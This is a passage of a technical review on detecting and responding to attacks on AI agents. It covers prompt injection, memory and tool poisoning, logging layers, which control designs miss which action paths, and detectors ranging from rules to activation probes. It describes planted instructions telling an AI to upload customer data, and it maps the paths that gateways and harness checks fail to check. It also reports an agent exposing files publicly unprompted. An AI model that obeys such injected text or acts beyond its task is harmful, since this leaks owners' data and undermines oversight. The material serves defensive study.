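# Detecting attacks on AI systems and agents, and responding automatically in milliseconds

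## Background: AI agents, their attackers and security monitoring

Detection and response is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks already under way. Software records what happens on an organisation's machines and networks, other software searches those records for signs of intrusion, and a security team decides how to respond. The practice was developed to monitor human users and conventional programs. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent can read files, run commands and send messages, often with the credentials of the person who deployed it. An attacker can turn an agent against its owner or use one to break into someone else's systems, and an agent can also do damage without an attacker.

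### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and use of tools. A chatbot stops after answering, but an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until the task is done or it needs a person. The software around the model is called the harness, though usage varies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects outside itself. The wider sense is more useful for security because a model produces only text, and the harness turns that text into action.

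*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will see: general instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which can reply with a final answer or with a tool call, a short structured request for the harness to do something. Here the reply is a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model uses the file's contents to make its next request, perhaps an edit. The loop stops when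 the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

A tool call has no effect on the machine until the harness carries it out, so the harness can log the request, refuse it or ask the user first. The extent of this protection depends on the product. Codex confines its own shell tool, which runs commands, to a sandbox (a restricted part of the machine), but it does not confine tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside services. Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own limits.

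### Prompt injection

The contents of README.md enter the same prompt as the user's request. If a stranger has added a sentence to that file telling any AI that edits it to upload the project's passwords first, the model may follow that instruction as well as the user's. This is an example of prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a CV with a hidden line recommending the applicant for interview.

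The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who wrote it to correct a comparison that many security professionals make. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, because the database engine treats the two differently. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can label some passages as more authoritative and train a model to respect the labels, which helps, but nothing in the mechanism enforces them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can trick into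 misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

Models have nonetheless become much harder to fool. The leading ones now resist the fixed attack texts used in early tests. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Persistent, automated attackers succeed more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of attacking agents revised their injected text up to 320 times per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, held out in 87 of 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66 through all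 320. Three models with downloadable weights held out in one scenario each. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the planted goal was an irrelevant tool call, not a harmful one. The figures therefore measure how well the model alone keeps to its user's instructions, not how often attackers hijack finished products.

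An attacker who needs hundreds of tries should be easy to notice, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of someone refining an attack. Defenders have reason not to rely on this too heavily, because an attacker can refine an injection on another model and send the victim only the finished text. In the contest, injections that beat the most robust models also worked against other models 44% to 81% of the time.

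Researchers have studied the text that goes into agents far more than the actions agents take, even though security teams are best equipped to monitor actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned malicious inputs, and fewer than 5% concerned the agent's actions, such as misuse of tools or escape from a sandbox. Papers on attack outnumbered papers on defence by 3.9 to 1.

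### How security teams detect and respond

Intrusion detection is much older than language models. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An intrusion detection system automates this work, and an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop the possible incidents it finds. The bulletin introduces NIST's full *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which has had no successor. NIST circulated a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it and later retired it.

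Detectors of this kind work in two main ways. Signature detection compares events with patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes that occurs in a particular piece of malware. It is fast and specific, but it misses new attacks. It works especially poorly against prompt injection, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal activity. It can catch unfamiliar attacks, but it also flags legitimate activity that is unusual.

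Some detectors watch network traffic and others watch individual machines. Laptops and servers, called endpoints, are usually monitored with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records which processes start, which files they touch and where they connect, and can cut the machine off from the network. Both kinds of detector send their records, called telemetry, to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which looks for connections between the records. A failed login, a new process and a large upload may each look harmless until the SIEM links them.

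Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them and directs the response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current advice on how to respond. Analysts start with triage, checking whether an incident has really occurred and then estimating its severity and urgency. They take cases in order of risk rather than arrival, because no team has the staff to handle every case at once. They then contain the attack to stop it from spreading, for instance by isolating a machine or revoking a credential. Finally, the team removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores the affected systems. Response and recovery now often take weeks or months, whereas they usually took a day or two when NIST issued its previous guide in 2012.

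Nelson and colleagues point out that a SOC team may prefer to watch an intruder for a while to learn how far the intrusion reaches, which conflicts with wanting to get back to normal quickly. A team that blocks attacks automatically makes this choice in advance.

### Three cases behind the same records

Discussions of AI and security often conflate situations that differ in who is at fault. One is an attack on an AI system, of which prompt injection is the standard example. Another is an attack that uses AI against an ordinary target. *Introduction to AIDR*, from the large security company CrowdStrike, mentions a state-sponsored group that automated 80% to 90% of its tactical operations in 2025, with AI doing reconnaissance, capturing credentials and moving between machines.

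In the remaining case there is no attacker. CrowdStrike's white paper *AIDR* describes a company's agent that was asked to share internal project files with colleagues. The agent put them on a public file-sharing service, where outsiders could read them. Nobody had compromised the agent; it used the public service because that was the shortest route to finishing the task. This is a vendor's anecdote, with no names or dates, but it is plausible. The exposure also counts as a security incident under the definition that Nelson and colleagues take from US law, which covers violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies whether or not anyone intended harm.

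Even specialists mix up types of attack. The CrowdStrike white paper describes what appears to be the same 2025 campaign as a prompt injection attack on the company that supplied the model. Kurakin and colleagues would call it a jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its own safeguards. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, and whoever defends that attacker's targets may never see the prompt.

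The cases are easy to confuse because they can leave the same traces. For example, an agent on a developer's laptop might compress a project folder and upload it to an unfamiliar address, using the developer's credentials. The agent may have read a poisoned README, an intruder may have got into the laptop and started the agent, or the developer may have asked it to send the folder to a contractor and it picked a bad way of doing so. The process, files and destination could look identical in all three cases. The main way to tell them apart is by the text that the agent read beforehand, which is one reason David C recommends logging a model's full input and output along with its tool calls.

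Stopping the upload is a sensible first move whatever the cause, but the next steps depend on whether it was an injection, an intruder or the agent's own bad choice. After an injection, the team has to find the poisoned text and check which other agents have read it. If there is an intruder, the team has to isolate the laptop, revoke the developer's credentials and search for other footholds, because narrowing the agent's permissions would leave the intruder in place. If the agent made a bad choice, the team only needs to take down the files and tighten the agent's permissions, and a full search for an attacker would waste a day of the developer's time.

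### "AI detection and response" as a product name

Security companies sell products for these problems under the name AI detection and response (AIDR), a product category with no agreed technical definition. CrowdStrike applies the term to threats "targeting and originating from AI systems". *What is AI detection and response (AIDR)?*, by the security monitoring company Expel, adds criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails, a threat even to organisations with no AI of their own. CyberDefenders' glossary entry, *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, uses the term only for protecting AI systems. Expel acknowledges that most vendors are still working out the scope.

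The products also observe different things. HiddenLayer, which was selling a product under this name before CrowdStrike was, advertises one that looks only at a model's vectorised inputs, the numbers that software makes from text or images before the model processes them. Such a product could not see the upload from the laptop. CrowdStrike (2025) launched its own version to protect the layer where prompts and agents interact. In a later white paper, CrowdStrike argues that the defining problem is the agent, not the prompt, and that the endpoint is the best place to watch agents. CrowdStrike has also built its business on the endpoint for more than a decade. A buyer learns little from the label alone and has to ask what the product can see and do.

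### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention limits what can go wrong before anyone knows whether an attack is happening. For example, an agent with no email tool cannot forward anybody's mail. David C favours such safeguards and repeats a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no tool that its owner would refuse to a stranger. The rule is sound, but it takes away much of what people want from an email assistant, and most organisations will accept some risk to keep the convenience. Detection deals with the remaining risk by judging whether something is wrong. Response acts on that judgement, so a mistaken judgement can lead to a mistaken response. An inline check has to finish before an action goes ahead, so it can both detect an attack and prevent it by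 refusing the action.

The case for taking people out of this sequence is that they are too slow. CrowdStrike argues that a product has to act in the milliseconds between a rogue tool call and the loss of data, before anyone could read an alert. Yet the company's introduction to the subject advises human review before a system isolates critical machines or blocks agents that bring in revenue. Both pieces of advice can be right, because wrongly refusing one upload usually does much less harm than wrongly shutting down a payment system. The hard part is deciding which responses a machine should carry out without waiting for a person.

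## What can be attacked and where the traces appear

Software that stops attacks has to work from records, which an attack on an AI agent leaves in several places. One log may contain the text that misled the model, another the resulting command, and a third the transfer of the stolen file. What a detector can catch depends on which part of the system the attacker targeted and where the defenders put their sensors.

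### What attackers can reach

Text is the easiest means of attack. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares attacks by what the attacker needs beforehand and how long the effect lasts. A prompt injection takes very little preparation, and its effect usually ends with the session. Until then, the attacker can use the agent's tools and leak anything the agent can access. The injected text appears in the model's input, and its effects appear in the tool calls that follow.

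The injections behind known incidents are mostly simple. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) sorts the wording of injections into six classes and applies them to thirteen incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026. Every incident included a plain instruction, and none combined more than three classes. Often the attackers were cleverer in how they hid the text from people, for instance in an HTML comment that a browser doesn't display. A useful log therefore has to include the text as the model received it, because hidden text wouldn't appear in a screenshot of the page.

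Many agents also search a store of company documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. An attacker who can write to that store can plant a document that does nothing until someone asks a question that retrieves it, and it stays there until someone removes it. The evidence is in the record of who added the document and the list of passages the search returned.

Attackers can also reach the model through tool descriptions, which it reads to decide which tool to call. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that an attacker can steer an agent by changing a tool's name, parameters or description, without running any code. The only trace may be the changed wording. To detect the change, the harness has to save a hash of each description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) when loading it.

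Skills carry more risk because they package instructions with a workflow and the permissions it needs. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) cites audits of public marketplaces in which up to a quarter of published skills had security-critical defects. If an attacker alters a skill after its developer signed it, the hash no longer matches. But if an attacker replaces a repaired skill with an older, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid, only the version number reveals the change. An update may also make a trusted skill malicious, which might show up as a new request for shell or network access.

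If an agent has memory, an attack can take effect long after the agent reads the malicious content. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions and recalled them later on other websites. The page and the harmful action appear in different sessions' logs, and an analyst can connect them only if the harness recorded where each memory came from. Memory systems often lose this information when they merge old entries. In 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on using it.

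Someone who copies an agent's credentials, such as an access token, can call the same services from another country, run up bills and look for other systems to enter. The agent's own machine may hold no record of this. The evidence is in the login and activity logs of the services that accepted the credentials.

Messages between agents let an attacker reach agents that never read anything from outside. One agent reads a poisoned page and passes a summary to the next, which treats it as trusted because it came from another agent. Each agent's log then records only part of the attack. The five cooperating agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) each write a separate log, so tracing a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached.

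The remaining targets are in the infrastructure behind the agents, including the data-processing pipelines that collect and convert files for training sets and document stores. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that "poisoning" can mean tampering with anything from pretraining data to monitoring logs, and the evidence differs in each case. Poisoned training data can give a future model a hidden trigger, and the only record may be a line in an import log from months earlier. Pipelines also open files from strangers, and a file that exploits the software reading it can give an attacker control of a machine inside the organisation. That kind of attack leaves conventional traces, such as an unexpected process or outgoing connection.

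Attackers target model-serving machines to use the model for free or to gain a foothold. *OllamaDrama* (2026) used a decoy server to measure attacks on exposed servers. Traces of unauthorized use appear in request logs, and those of a takeover in process records. Attackers may also want to steal or alter the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Theft appears as a very large outgoing transfer. Tampering with weights or a software package breaks the file's signature, unless the attacker changed the file before the publisher signed it, in which case every later signature check will pass.

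### Where a sensor can sit

The deepest place to look for traces of an attack is inside the model. Whoever runs a model can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, and look for signs of manipulation that never appear in its output. Customers who rent a model over the internet don't have this access. The server also holds state that a prompt log leaves out. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the harness deleted an abandoned exchange from the prompt, but the server kept the computations it had cached for that exchange. Those cached computations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

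A model gateway is a proxy between the harness and the model. It gives a company one place to record every prompt and reply, including the tool calls the model requests. It doesn't record whether the harness carried out those calls or what happened next.

The harness has the best record of why an agent acted. It holds the user's request, the name and arguments of each tool call, and the surrounding conversation, so an analyst can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. But it records only the actions that pass through it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that these logs can miss scripts that the agent writes and runs, compiled programs, and child processes without their own logging code. If an agent writes and runs a script called `report.py`, the harness may log one command but none of the forty network connections the script opens.

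Almost all of this activity goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, because programs use it to open files, start processes and send data. On Linux, security tools can attach small monitoring programs to these operations using eBPF. A kernel sensor records that a process opened a certain file and connected to a certain address, but a nightly backup and a theft can produce the same two records. The sensor also records the activity of every other program on the machine. Some tools partly explain these records by capturing the agent's conversation with the model before encryption and matching it to system activity. *AgentLoupe* (2026) reports that the leading tool of this kind, AgentSight, follows only the agent's own process and its descendants. If a hijacked agent adds an hourly job to the system scheduler, the scheduler starts that job long after the agent has exited, and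 AgentSight doesn't link the two. AgentLoupe instead attaches a label in the kernel to the resources the agent touches, and the label remains after the agent exits.

Network sensors record which machines communicate, when and how much, including machines with no monitoring software installed. But encryption usually hides the content, and an upload to a popular file-sharing service looks like ordinary office traffic. Identity and cloud logs record who logged in, from where, and which stored files they opened. These logs are often the only evidence of a stolen token, and an intruder who takes over the agent's machine can't easily erase them. But if an agent works with its owner's credentials, the logs attribute everything it does to the owner.

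### Measuring what controls miss

Sellers of security controls rarely publish which of an agent's actions their product can check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) built a framework to measure this. They listed 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect on the world, then worked out which of those paths each of eight control designs could check. They drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, so it may be incomplete.

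One design has no controls. Three use a tool gateway, which sits between the harness and its tool servers (separate programs that provide tools). Model gateways are different, and Toyoda and colleagues put those that handle only model traffic in the same class as having no control, because no action passes through them. Three more designs place the check in the harness: its own permission settings, those settings plus a tool gateway, or a policy engine within the harness process. These three check the same paths and share a column below. The last design works in the kernel.

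| Path | Tool gateway | Gateway, direct network blocked | Gateway for all tool servers, direct network blocked | Harness (three designs) | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool running in the harness, affecting only its memory | missed | missed | missed | checked | missed |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness process | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | missed | missed | missed | checked | checked |
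| Background process that outlives its tool call | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Direct network connection | missed | blocked | blocked | missed | checked |
| Local go-between, such as a database on the same machine | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a tool server run as a child process | missed | missed | checked | checked | checked |
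| Call to a tool server over another local channel | missed | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server call made from inside another tool | depends | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or background service | missed | missed | missed | missed | depends |
| Harness acting on the model's text without a tool call | missed | depends | depends | missed | checked |
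| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |

"Checked" means that the action passes a point where the control can allow or refuse it, and "blocked" means that something else, such as a firewall, stops it. "Depends" means that the result varies with how a particular system is set up. A basic tool gateway reliably checks one of the 15 paths, the harness checks five and the kernel checks 13. Every design outside the kernel misses five of the paths, so adding a gateway to harness controls gives more detail about the same actions without covering new ones. Yet gateways were the largest group of products that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

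The row on direct operations is debatable. The paper's example is the built-in file tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A harness can check a request for such a tool before running it, but it can't check anything else the tool's code does once it is running.

To test the table, the researchers ran the same 15 actions under each design. They replayed the instructions through a real harness called Pi, without a model, so that every run was identical. Before each run, they checked that the control was working by making sure it refused a forbidden action. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its record with the control's own log. If the kernel record showed an action on which the control had made no decision, they counted the control as bypassed. They accepted a refusal only if the kernel record confirmed that the action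 hadn't happened.

Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct file writes, process launches, network connections and attempts to read credentials. The harness and gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the direct actions. ActPlane, the kernel control, checked seven of the eight direct actions and killed one forbidden process. It missed a network message sent over UDP, a less common protocol, and all seven tool calls, although the table lists most kinds of tool call under the kernel. A kernel control covers only the operations its makers have connected it to. The two sets of results add up to 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good argument for using both kinds of control, though the researchers didn't run them together.

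The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis. The gateway results were the same on a second harness, OpenClaw, but the researchers tested only one design on both. ActPlane loaded on just one of the Linux kernel versions they tried. A control can also check a theft and allow it, so a checked action is not necessarily safe.

### One poisoned document, layer by layer

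Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's proposal. White text on the white page tells any AI reading it to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the proposal, downloads the list from company storage and runs `curl`, a common transfer program, to upload it. Each layer keeps a different record:

| Layer | What it records | How to link it to the task |
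|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | A prompt containing the hidden sentence, then a reply requesting the upload | Trace identifier |
| Harness | The employee's request, the reading of `proposal.docx`, the download and the full upload command | Trace identifier |
| Kernel | A shell starts `curl`, which opens `customers.csv` and connects to 203.0.113.7 | Process number and time |
| Network | The laptop sends 2 megabytes to 203.0.113.7, an address new to the company | Laptop address, port and time |
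| Identity and cloud | The employee's token downloads `customers.csv` | Trace identifier if the storage service logs it, otherwise token and time |

The trace identifier is a long random number that the harness creates when the task begins. Each timed step, called a span, carries the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that caused it. When one program calls another over a network, it can pass these identifiers in a standard header called W3C Trace Context. *Traccia* (2026), a monitoring platform for AI systems, uses these headers to keep steps linked when several agents work together.

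`curl` doesn't add the header by itself, and the kernel's records don't include trace information. The harness can link the records by saving the process number of each shell it starts. An analyst can then follow the kernel record from that shell to `curl`, and use the connection's port and time to find the matching network record. This lets the analyst trace the unfamiliar address back to the sentence in the proposal. Without the prompt, the remaining records would be equally consistent with an intruder or a dishonest employee.

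The trace shows the order of events but not their cause. The agent read the proposal before it uploaded the list, but it also read the employee's request and perhaps a dozen other files. A person or a detector still has to find the passage containing the instruction to upload the list.

### Shared names for attacks and records

Analysts can compare attacks and combine records more easily if everyone uses the same names. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the best-known catalogue of intruders' methods, ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out in October 2026 and added techniques that involve AI. This version lists 227 techniques for company systems and 106 kinds of record, such as Process Creation, File Access and Logon Session Creation. Matching raw records to techniques is still difficult. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry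 to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that existing tools depend on detection rules, which cover only a fraction of the catalogue.

ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Its agent techniques include poisoning an agent's memory and altering its configuration. MITRE also grades techniques by evidence (*Updates*, 2025): "feasible" if research has shown they work, "demonstrated" if a test on a realistic system has succeeded, and "realized" if they have been used in a real attack. Security teams can use the grades to decide what to monitor first. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a collaboration with companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, mapped attacks on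 OpenClaw to ATLAS and identified techniques that many of the attacks relied on, which are good places for sensors.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, offers a list of priorities for people who build agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the ten risks in order:

1. Agent goal hijack, which includes prompt injection
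2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Cascading failures and rogue agents can occur without an attacker, so the list covers accidents as well as intrusions. It has no separate entry for theft of model weights.

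Catalogues also omit some types of attack. *SoK: PIAtlas* compared 29 classification schemes and found that only eight, including ATLAS, had a category for text that imitates a system's own messages, such as a fake error notice. OWASP's separate list for language model applications lacked one, although three quarters of the attack templates in one competition used this technique.

ATLAS and OWASP name attacks, while OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the records that software produces about itself. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for model calls, tool calls, agent steps and token counts, so one search can cover agents from several suppliers. For example, the field `gen_ai.operation.name` records the type of operation. But the conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository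 in June 2026 and had made no official release by late August. In November, *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) still listed their status as "Development".

They also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever text moves between the prompt, the session history, memory and the outside world. Each record would state the text's source and trust level and any approval behind an action. It would also include a hash of the previous record, so that nobody could delete an entry unnoticed. They tested the idea on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. OpenTelemetry's standard records revealed 23% of the faults and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. A plain log of tool calls revealed 17% with no false alarms. The fuller records revealed 98% with no false alarms, and identified the step where the fault began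 just as often. However, Shah and Kathrotia chose kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose. The standard records' poor result is more convincing than the 98%, because a log with no field for the source of a memory can't show where that memory came from.

### The cost of keeping full prompts

Recording everything takes a lot of storage, mainly because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so a log that saves each full prompt stores the early text repeatedly. If each of 100 model calls adds 2,000 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes, the last prompt is 800 kilobytes long but the log reaches about 40 megabytes. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash avoids nearly all of this. Shah and Kathrotia's records average about half a kilobyte, so a run with a thousand of them needs half a megabyte plus one copy of the text. A million such runs a day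 would still produce half a terabyte of records. Logs for agents that work by looking at a screen are far larger, because a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a full prompt log is a second copy of everything the agents have read, including contracts, private emails and passwords that someone left in a file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count insiders with access to logs among the attackers an organisation has to plan for. Some software, such as the agent-building framework *EffGen* (2026), removes access keys and other known patterns before saving anything. This works for keys, which have a recognisable format, but not for a paragraph about somebody's illness. Heavier redaction may also delete the injected sentence that investigators are looking for.

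Hashes are a partial solution. A team that has found one poisoned document can search for its hash to learn which other agents read it, without keeping the text of everything else. The search fails if the attacker changes a single character in each copy, and hashes don't help find poisoned documents that nobody has noticed yet. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which outsiders can't reverse by guessing, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. They add that the record of where a memory came from has to be kept as long as the memory itself. If an agent never deletes its memories, its operator has to keep the conversations they came from indefinitely, which most privacy officers won't want.

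## How detectors decide that something is an attack

A detector computes a yes-or-no result or a score from telemetry and raises an alert if the result meets a condition its operator has chosen. Detectors differ mainly in how much context they consider. A rule that examines only the network connection used for an upload finishes in microseconds but cannot determine why the agent opened it. A language model that reads the whole session can determine whether the user asked for the upload, but it takes seconds. The delays in this table are given as orders of magnitude because they vary with hardware.

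| Detector | What it reads | Typical delay | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | An event, such as an opened file | Microseconds | Writing and updating rules | Harm that no rule describes |
| Decoy credential | Attempts to log in with a fake key | Seconds to minutes after use | Almost none | Intruders who never try the key |
| Small text classifier | Text on its way into the prompt | Tens of milliseconds per passage | Running a small model on everything the agent reads | What the user asked for |
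| Behavioural baseline | Measurements of each step in a run | About a millisecond | Recalibration for each deployment | False content in normal-looking steps |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model | Almost none | Labelled examples for each model | Misbehaviour unlike the examples |
| Language model as judge | The action, earlier steps and often written reasoning | Seconds, or minutes for an investigation | Thousands of tokens per check | Anything missing from the records |

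### Fixed rules and decoys

A rule against unknown destinations can catch the customer-list upload that the poisoned proposal caused. Software checks the address in the connection record against a list of approved destinations and raises an alert if it isn't there. Another common rule raises an alert when an agent opens a file that holds passwords or access keys.

Rules about outcomes are harder to evade than rules about suspicious phrases, because stolen data has to leave the company's machines however the attacker words the instruction. Analysts also like outcome rules because they can see exactly which condition triggered the alert. But legitimate requests can produce the same outcome, so these rules can also fire when an employee asks the agent to send a quotation to a new customer's server.

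A decoy credential mostly avoids that ambiguity. The defender leaves a fake access key where an intruder would look and has the service that issued it raise an alert if anyone tries to log in with it. No legitimate process needs the key, so nearly every alert deserves attention. The alert may take seconds if it comes straight from the service, or minutes if it passes through cloud logs, and by then the intruder may already have taken real files.

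Agents make decoy alarms a little harder to interpret. A coding agent may read every file in a folder, as a backup program does, so the alarm should go off only when something tries to use the decoy key. An agent that is stuck on its task might also try the key on its own initiative, and its owner would want to know even though there is no intruder.

### Small text classifiers

A text classifier can examine the proposal before the agent reads it. The classifier is a small language model, usually with well under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers train it on many passages they have labelled as injections or harmless text. The harness splits the proposal into passages of a few hundred tokens, and the classifier estimates the probability that each one is an injection. If any probability exceeds a threshold, the harness can withhold the proposal. This is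 fast enough for an inline check, although a long document has more passages to classify.

The classifier usually has no access to the user's request or to what the agent does next, so it can only measure how closely a passage resembles the injections in its training data. A security newsletter that quotes an injection resembles them very closely. Ordinary business documents can resemble them too, because they are full of instructions such as "send the signed copy to this address". Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless documents.

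Developers often test these classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks. Detectors of every kind that are tested only this way do worse, sometimes much worse, against attackers who change their approach after a failure, so a detection rate from a fixed collection is best read as an upper limit.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a form of anomaly detection fitted to runs that went well, so it needs no examples of attacks. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one to detect when agents get stuck in loops, pile up tool errors, drift from their goal or absorb corrupted data. The paper is not mainly about attacks, and Dubey introduced most of the failures deliberately. But a hijacked agent may also depart from its usual behaviour, so the method is relevant to security.

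The software describes each step of a run with 43 to 60 numbers. They summarise what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, which action the agent took, how long the action took and whether it caused an error. A small network predicts each step's numbers from those of earlier steps. The difference between the predicted and actual numbers is the surprise at that step. Fitting the network takes only 1.7 seconds because most of its connections keep their random starting values.

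A gradual problem may never produce one very surprising step, so the detector keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t, scaled so that normal steps average about zero, and κ is a small allowance subtracted at each step. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2.5. A run with a surprise of 0.8 at every step adds 0.3 to the total each time and sets off the alarm at the ninth step, when the total reaches 2.7. A detector that compared each step with the threshold separately would never raise an alarm on this run. In normal runs, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero.

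Dubey's detector keeps separate totals for the agent's text, its uncertainty and its actions, and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a threshold. Dubey sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, would have set off an alarm. Collecting the measurements takes a median of 674 microseconds per step and scoring them takes about 200 more, so the whole check usually takes less than a millisecond. The agent's model may need seconds to write its next tool call.

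Dubey tested the approach on 2,823 runs, using three small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the nine sets of live runs in the main comparison, the detector caught 48% to 100% of loops, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. This weakness matters for security because a prompt injection also arrives as content, and the steps that follow may look normal. Adding measurements that compare a query with its results raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. On 604 runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe, the detector caught 31% of the unsafe ones. It did best on actions with excessive privileges (51%) and worst on inaccurate information (4%).

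The running total also needs time to build up. In another outside collection, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start, and the detector caught fewer than 5% of all failures there. It would be better at detecting an agent that spends an hour exploring a network than one that sends off a file in two steps.

A baseline also has to match the model it monitors. When Dubey fitted a baseline to one model's runs and applied it to another model doing the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to the new model largely restored its ability to tell good runs from bad ones. An organisation that changes its agent's model every few months would have to collect healthy runs and recalibrate each time.

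A much simpler check did better on some tasks. When an agent reported a total, software recalculated it from the tool results the agent had received. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the baseline caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. A fixed rule can beat a statistical detector where a correct result is easy to define, though few attacks show up as a wrong total.

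### Probes on a model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that usually reads the activations from one of a model's layers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the basic method. Developers collect text that they have labelled as concerning or harmless, run it through the model and save the activations of the chosen layer. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight. For a new token, the probe computes:

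p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

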